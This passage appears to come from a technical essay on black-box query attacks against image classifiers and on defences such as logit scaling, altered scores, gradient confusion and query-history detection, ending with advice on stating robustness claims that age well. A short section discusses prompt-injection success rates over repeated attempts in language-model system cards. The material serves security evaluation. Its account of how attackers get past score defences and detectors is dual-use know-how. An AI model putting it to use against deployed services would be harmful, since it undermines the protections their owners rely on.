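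On the ImageNet ResNet-50, with m between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 59.6% and SignHunter's from 100% to 24.5%. With m up to 1,000, the rates fell to 48.5% and 21.4%. Averaging ten answers per step helped the attacks little against the wider range. The paper acknowledges that the defence guarantees nothing and that enough repeated queries could remove the randomness.

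The wider range nearly hides the scores. For the two logits above, m exceeds 5 in more than 99% of queries, and the service then reports a probability above 0.99 for the top class whatever the attacker changes. The wider range also misleads honest users who need to know how sure the classifier is.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) describes another defence without randomness. For each query, the service uses its model's weights to compute how the scores depend on the picture. It then looks for probabilities close to the true ones, with the same top class, whose apparent slope points as far as possible from the real one. The altered-scores defence reverses the margin by a fixed rule, whereas this one works out a misleading direction for each picture.

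They also prove how often this misleads an attacker who tests small random changes. If the real and apparent slopes differ by an angle θ, the attacker misjudges about θ/180° of the changes. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25° to 28°, which by this formula means misjudging about 15% of small changes. With altered scores, the angle settled at 8° to 10°, or about 5%. Square Attack makes large changes, so the formula is only a rough guide to its errors.

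Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per picture, a tenth of the budget in *Random Logit Scaling*. Both papers attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with Square Attack at an epsilon of 0.05, on 1,000 pictures each, though not necessarily the same ones:

| Defence | Success within 1,000 queries | Success within 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 80.5% | 89.8% |
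| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 47.3% | 59.9% |
| Altered scores, sine version | 43.4% | 45.8% (81.4% with the pendulum attack) |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | Not reported |

Successful attacks on gradient confusion took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network, because the defence stopped almost every attack that did not succeed at once. The average again covers only successes, so taken alone it makes the defended network look ten times easier to fool.

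Which defense leads depends on the network and the attack. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of pictures with gradient confusion and 26.7% with altered scores. Javeri and colleagues rank gradient confusion first there because they count the better of two informed attacks, averaging and the pendulum attack. By that measure, attacks succeeded on 30.1% of pictures with gradient confusion, 36.2% with logit scaling and 40.5% with altered scores.

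Neither of those attacks targets gradient confusion. Averaging removes randomness, which gradient confusion doesn't use, and the pendulum attack exploits the regular ups and downs of altered scores. Both did worse against gradient confusion than ordinary Square Attack, which suggests they were the wrong tests. An attack designed for this defence could do much better, as happened with altered scores.

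### The limit set by label-only attacks

Defences that alter scores, scale logits or confuse gradients deliberately leave the predicted label unchanged, so they have no effect on an attacker who uses only the label. *Random Logit Scaling* and Chen and colleagues both acknowledge this, but regard label-only attacks as a smaller threat because they need thousands of queries.

That argument was stronger before 2020. RayS could fool an undefended DenseNet-121 on 93% of images within 5,000 queries. Adding logit scaling would not have changed the labels RayS received, so its result would have been the same. The defence might still have limited Square Attack to fooling the network on about half the images within 10,000 queries. A claim of robustness to 10,000 queries based on Square Attack alone would therefore already have been wrong when it was published.

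Hiding or distorting scores can at most force the attacker to use only labels. For untargeted attacks on undefended networks, that raises the typical number of queries from tens to hundreds. Targeted label-only attacks still take far more, so score defences help more against an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer.

### Detecting attacks from query history

A service can also look for the many slightly different versions of one picture that most attacks send. In 2019 Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed keeping each account's recent queries and checking new ones against them, since honest customers rarely send long runs of near-copies. Attackers who see only the label are the easiest to detect this way because they may need thousands of queries.

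*Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the first defence of its kind against query attacks. The defence depends on linking queries to the right person, through an account or an internet address, and on attackers not working together. A later system, Blacklight, removes the need for accounts by comparing compact fingerprints of the queries. But later attacks have evaded published detectors of both kinds.

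Even an imperfect detector can force an attacker to use more accounts. Suppose it closes an account after 50 near-identical queries. On ResNet-50, the average Bandits attack takes 727 queries and would need 15 accounts, while the average Square Attack takes 73 and would need two. The median Square Attack takes 11 queries, so it would finish before the detector reacted. BASES needed about two queries for most of its targets, which leaves hardly any pattern to detect.

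The detector therefore gives less protection as attacks need fewer queries, just as charging for each query does. Lowering the threshold restores some of that protection, but if it is set too low, the detector will also close the accounts of customers who send several frames from one video or several crops of one photograph.

### Attempts against language models

Developers of language models make claims of the same form. Some of the safety reports, called system cards, that they published with new models in 2025 and 2026 give an attack's success rate after 1, 10 or 100 attempts. Some of these rates are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

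Reporting several numbers of attempts is a real improvement on reporting one. Two models can both fail on 1% of first attempts and still differ greatly. In this hypothetical example, the first model has a 1% chance of failing at every attempt, while the second always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the others:

| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
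| 1% chance at every attempt | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 1% of tasks always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3% chance at every attempt | 3% | 26.3% | 95.2% |

The last row shows the first model after attackers have found prompts that work three times as often. Raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 3% takes an attacker with 100 attempts from a good chance of success to near certainty. The card gives a fixed number of attempts, but their quality depends on who made them and when. An attempt may also be either a ready-made prompt or a step in an automated search that learns from earlier replies, so figures from different cards are comparable only if they count similar attempts.

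### What stays fixed and what erodes

A test result remains a true record of what was tested, such as the share of a set of pictures that Square Attack, with its 2019 settings, broke within 10,000 queries. The network's weights, the perturbation bound and the kind of answer the service returns also stay fixed until the owner changes them. For the same weights and bound, a given picture either has an adversarial example or doesn't, even if nobody knows which.

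The record becomes a less reliable guide to future attackers over time, because they may have better algorithms, better surrogates and more computing power to prepare with. Surrogates can improve even if nobody works on attacks, since every published classifier for similar pictures is a potential surrogate. As new attacks appear, the set of pictures that have withstood every attack can shrink but cannot grow.

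Better attacks can invalidate a large part of a robustness claim. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues tested, anyone relying on Square Attack alone would have counted as robust at least 28% of the images that AutoAttack had shown to be vulnerable.

### Stating a claim so that it can age

A useful claim starts by naming the best attack tried and its date. From "withstood Square Attack (2019) and RayS (2020), tested in October 2026", a reader in 2030 can see which newer attacks are missing, which they can't do from "withstood 10,000 queries". If the defence alters scores or adds randomness, the list should include an attack designed against that defence, with a budget large enough for it to work. In 2022, the pendulum attack would have needed thousands of queries to expose altered scores.

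The claim should also state what access and surrogate models it assumes the attacker has. A network that withstands 10,000 queries from an attacker with no surrogate may fall to two queries from an attacker with 20 surrogates. If the owner assumes that no similar model exists, the claim should say so, because the public release of one could later make that assumption false.

A robustness claim needs the whole curve of attack success against queries, because a single success rate at the end of the budget doesn't show whether success was still rising. Even the two points that Chen and colleagues report are informative. Under Square Attack, accuracy with random noise fell from 60.8% at 100 queries to 49.2% at 2,500, and was probably still falling. Accuracy with altered scores barely changed, from 81.4% to 80.6%.

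However, a flat curve may mean either that the remaining pictures have no adversarial examples or that the attack is failing to make progress. Reporting a white-box result with the curve helps to distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues concede that altering the scores does not improve robustness against an attacker with the weights, so their flat curve meant that Square Attack was failing to make progress, and the pendulum attack later overcame this. The white-box test has to attack the underlying network, because the altered scores can also mislead some white-box attacks. For small perturbations, a certified figure is better still, because no later attack can lower it.

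The last items are a margin and an expiry date. Cryptographers assume a yearly loss when they choose key lengths, as Lenstra and Verheul did, and an owner can do the same with queries. If the typical attack needs q₀ queries today and the count falls by b bits a year, then after t years it needs

q₀ / 2^(b·t)

The ResNet-50 owner from the start of this section had a median of 136 queries and a limit of 100, which is a margin of only 0.44 bits. The table shows how long that margin lasts, and the limit that would still have been below the median after three years:

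| Assumed loss | Median falls to 100 after | Limit that lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits a year | 11 months | 48 queries |
| 1 bit a year | 5 months | 17 queries |
| 2 bits a year | 3 months | 2 queries |

The actual loss was larger than any of these. From Bandits to Square Attack, the median query count on ResNet-50 fell by 3.6 bits in about 17 months, or roughly 2.6 bits a year. If an owner had cautiously assumed 1 bit a year and set the limit at 17 queries, the median would have dropped below that limit in less than half the planned time. After 2019, the query count for attacks without surrogates largely stopped falling, so an owner who assumed 2.6 bits a year from then on would have been far too pessimistic.

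Attacks improve in jumps, so no single rate fits their history. The expiry date is therefore best used as a date for retesting, which should move earlier if a clearly better attack is published. A query limit based on the median is lenient, because half of the successful attacks need fewer queries. An owner who wants to protect 99% of pictures has to start from the number of queries at which the attack has broken 1%, which may be just one.

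### The case for a budget claim

Many attackers can only query the model. Someone trying to get a picture past a commercial filter usually has no access to the weights, pays for each answer and risks losing the account. Needing 3,000 queries instead of 100 makes a practical difference to them, even though the network is equally vulnerable. In the pendulum tests, 10,000 successful attacks on the network with altered scores would have cost at least $70,000 at the 2018 price, compared with about $2,800 on the undefended network.

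The protection also adds little computation. Logit scaling takes one multiplication and gradient confusion adds about 15% to the time per query, while adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by several points. The two approaches can work together. Chen and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with l2 changes, which it had not been trained to resist, using a bound of 2.5 and 2,500 queries. The network's accuracy was 25.2% on its own and 73.7% with altered scores added. An attacker who knew the scores were altered would narrow that gap, but would still have to overcome both defences.

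The owner of a classifier can also use a budget claim to monitor accounts for attacks. If the best known attack takes about 3,000 queries per picture, an account that sends 3,000 near-copies of one picture is worth investigating. The owner can also compare two versions of the classifier fairly by testing them with the same attacks, pictures and query budget, even if both results will be out of date in a year.

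Future attacks matter less for a hosted classifier than for encryption. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it in 20 years, so a cipher has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. A query attack on a hosted classifier works only while the service is answering. When a better attack appears, the owner can lower the query limit, change the defence or replace the network, and the attack then has to work against the new system. If the owner of a photo filter retests it every few months, a robustness claim may need to hold only until the next test. A claim about a classifier built into a car or a medical device, which may run for years without an update, needs to hold much longer.
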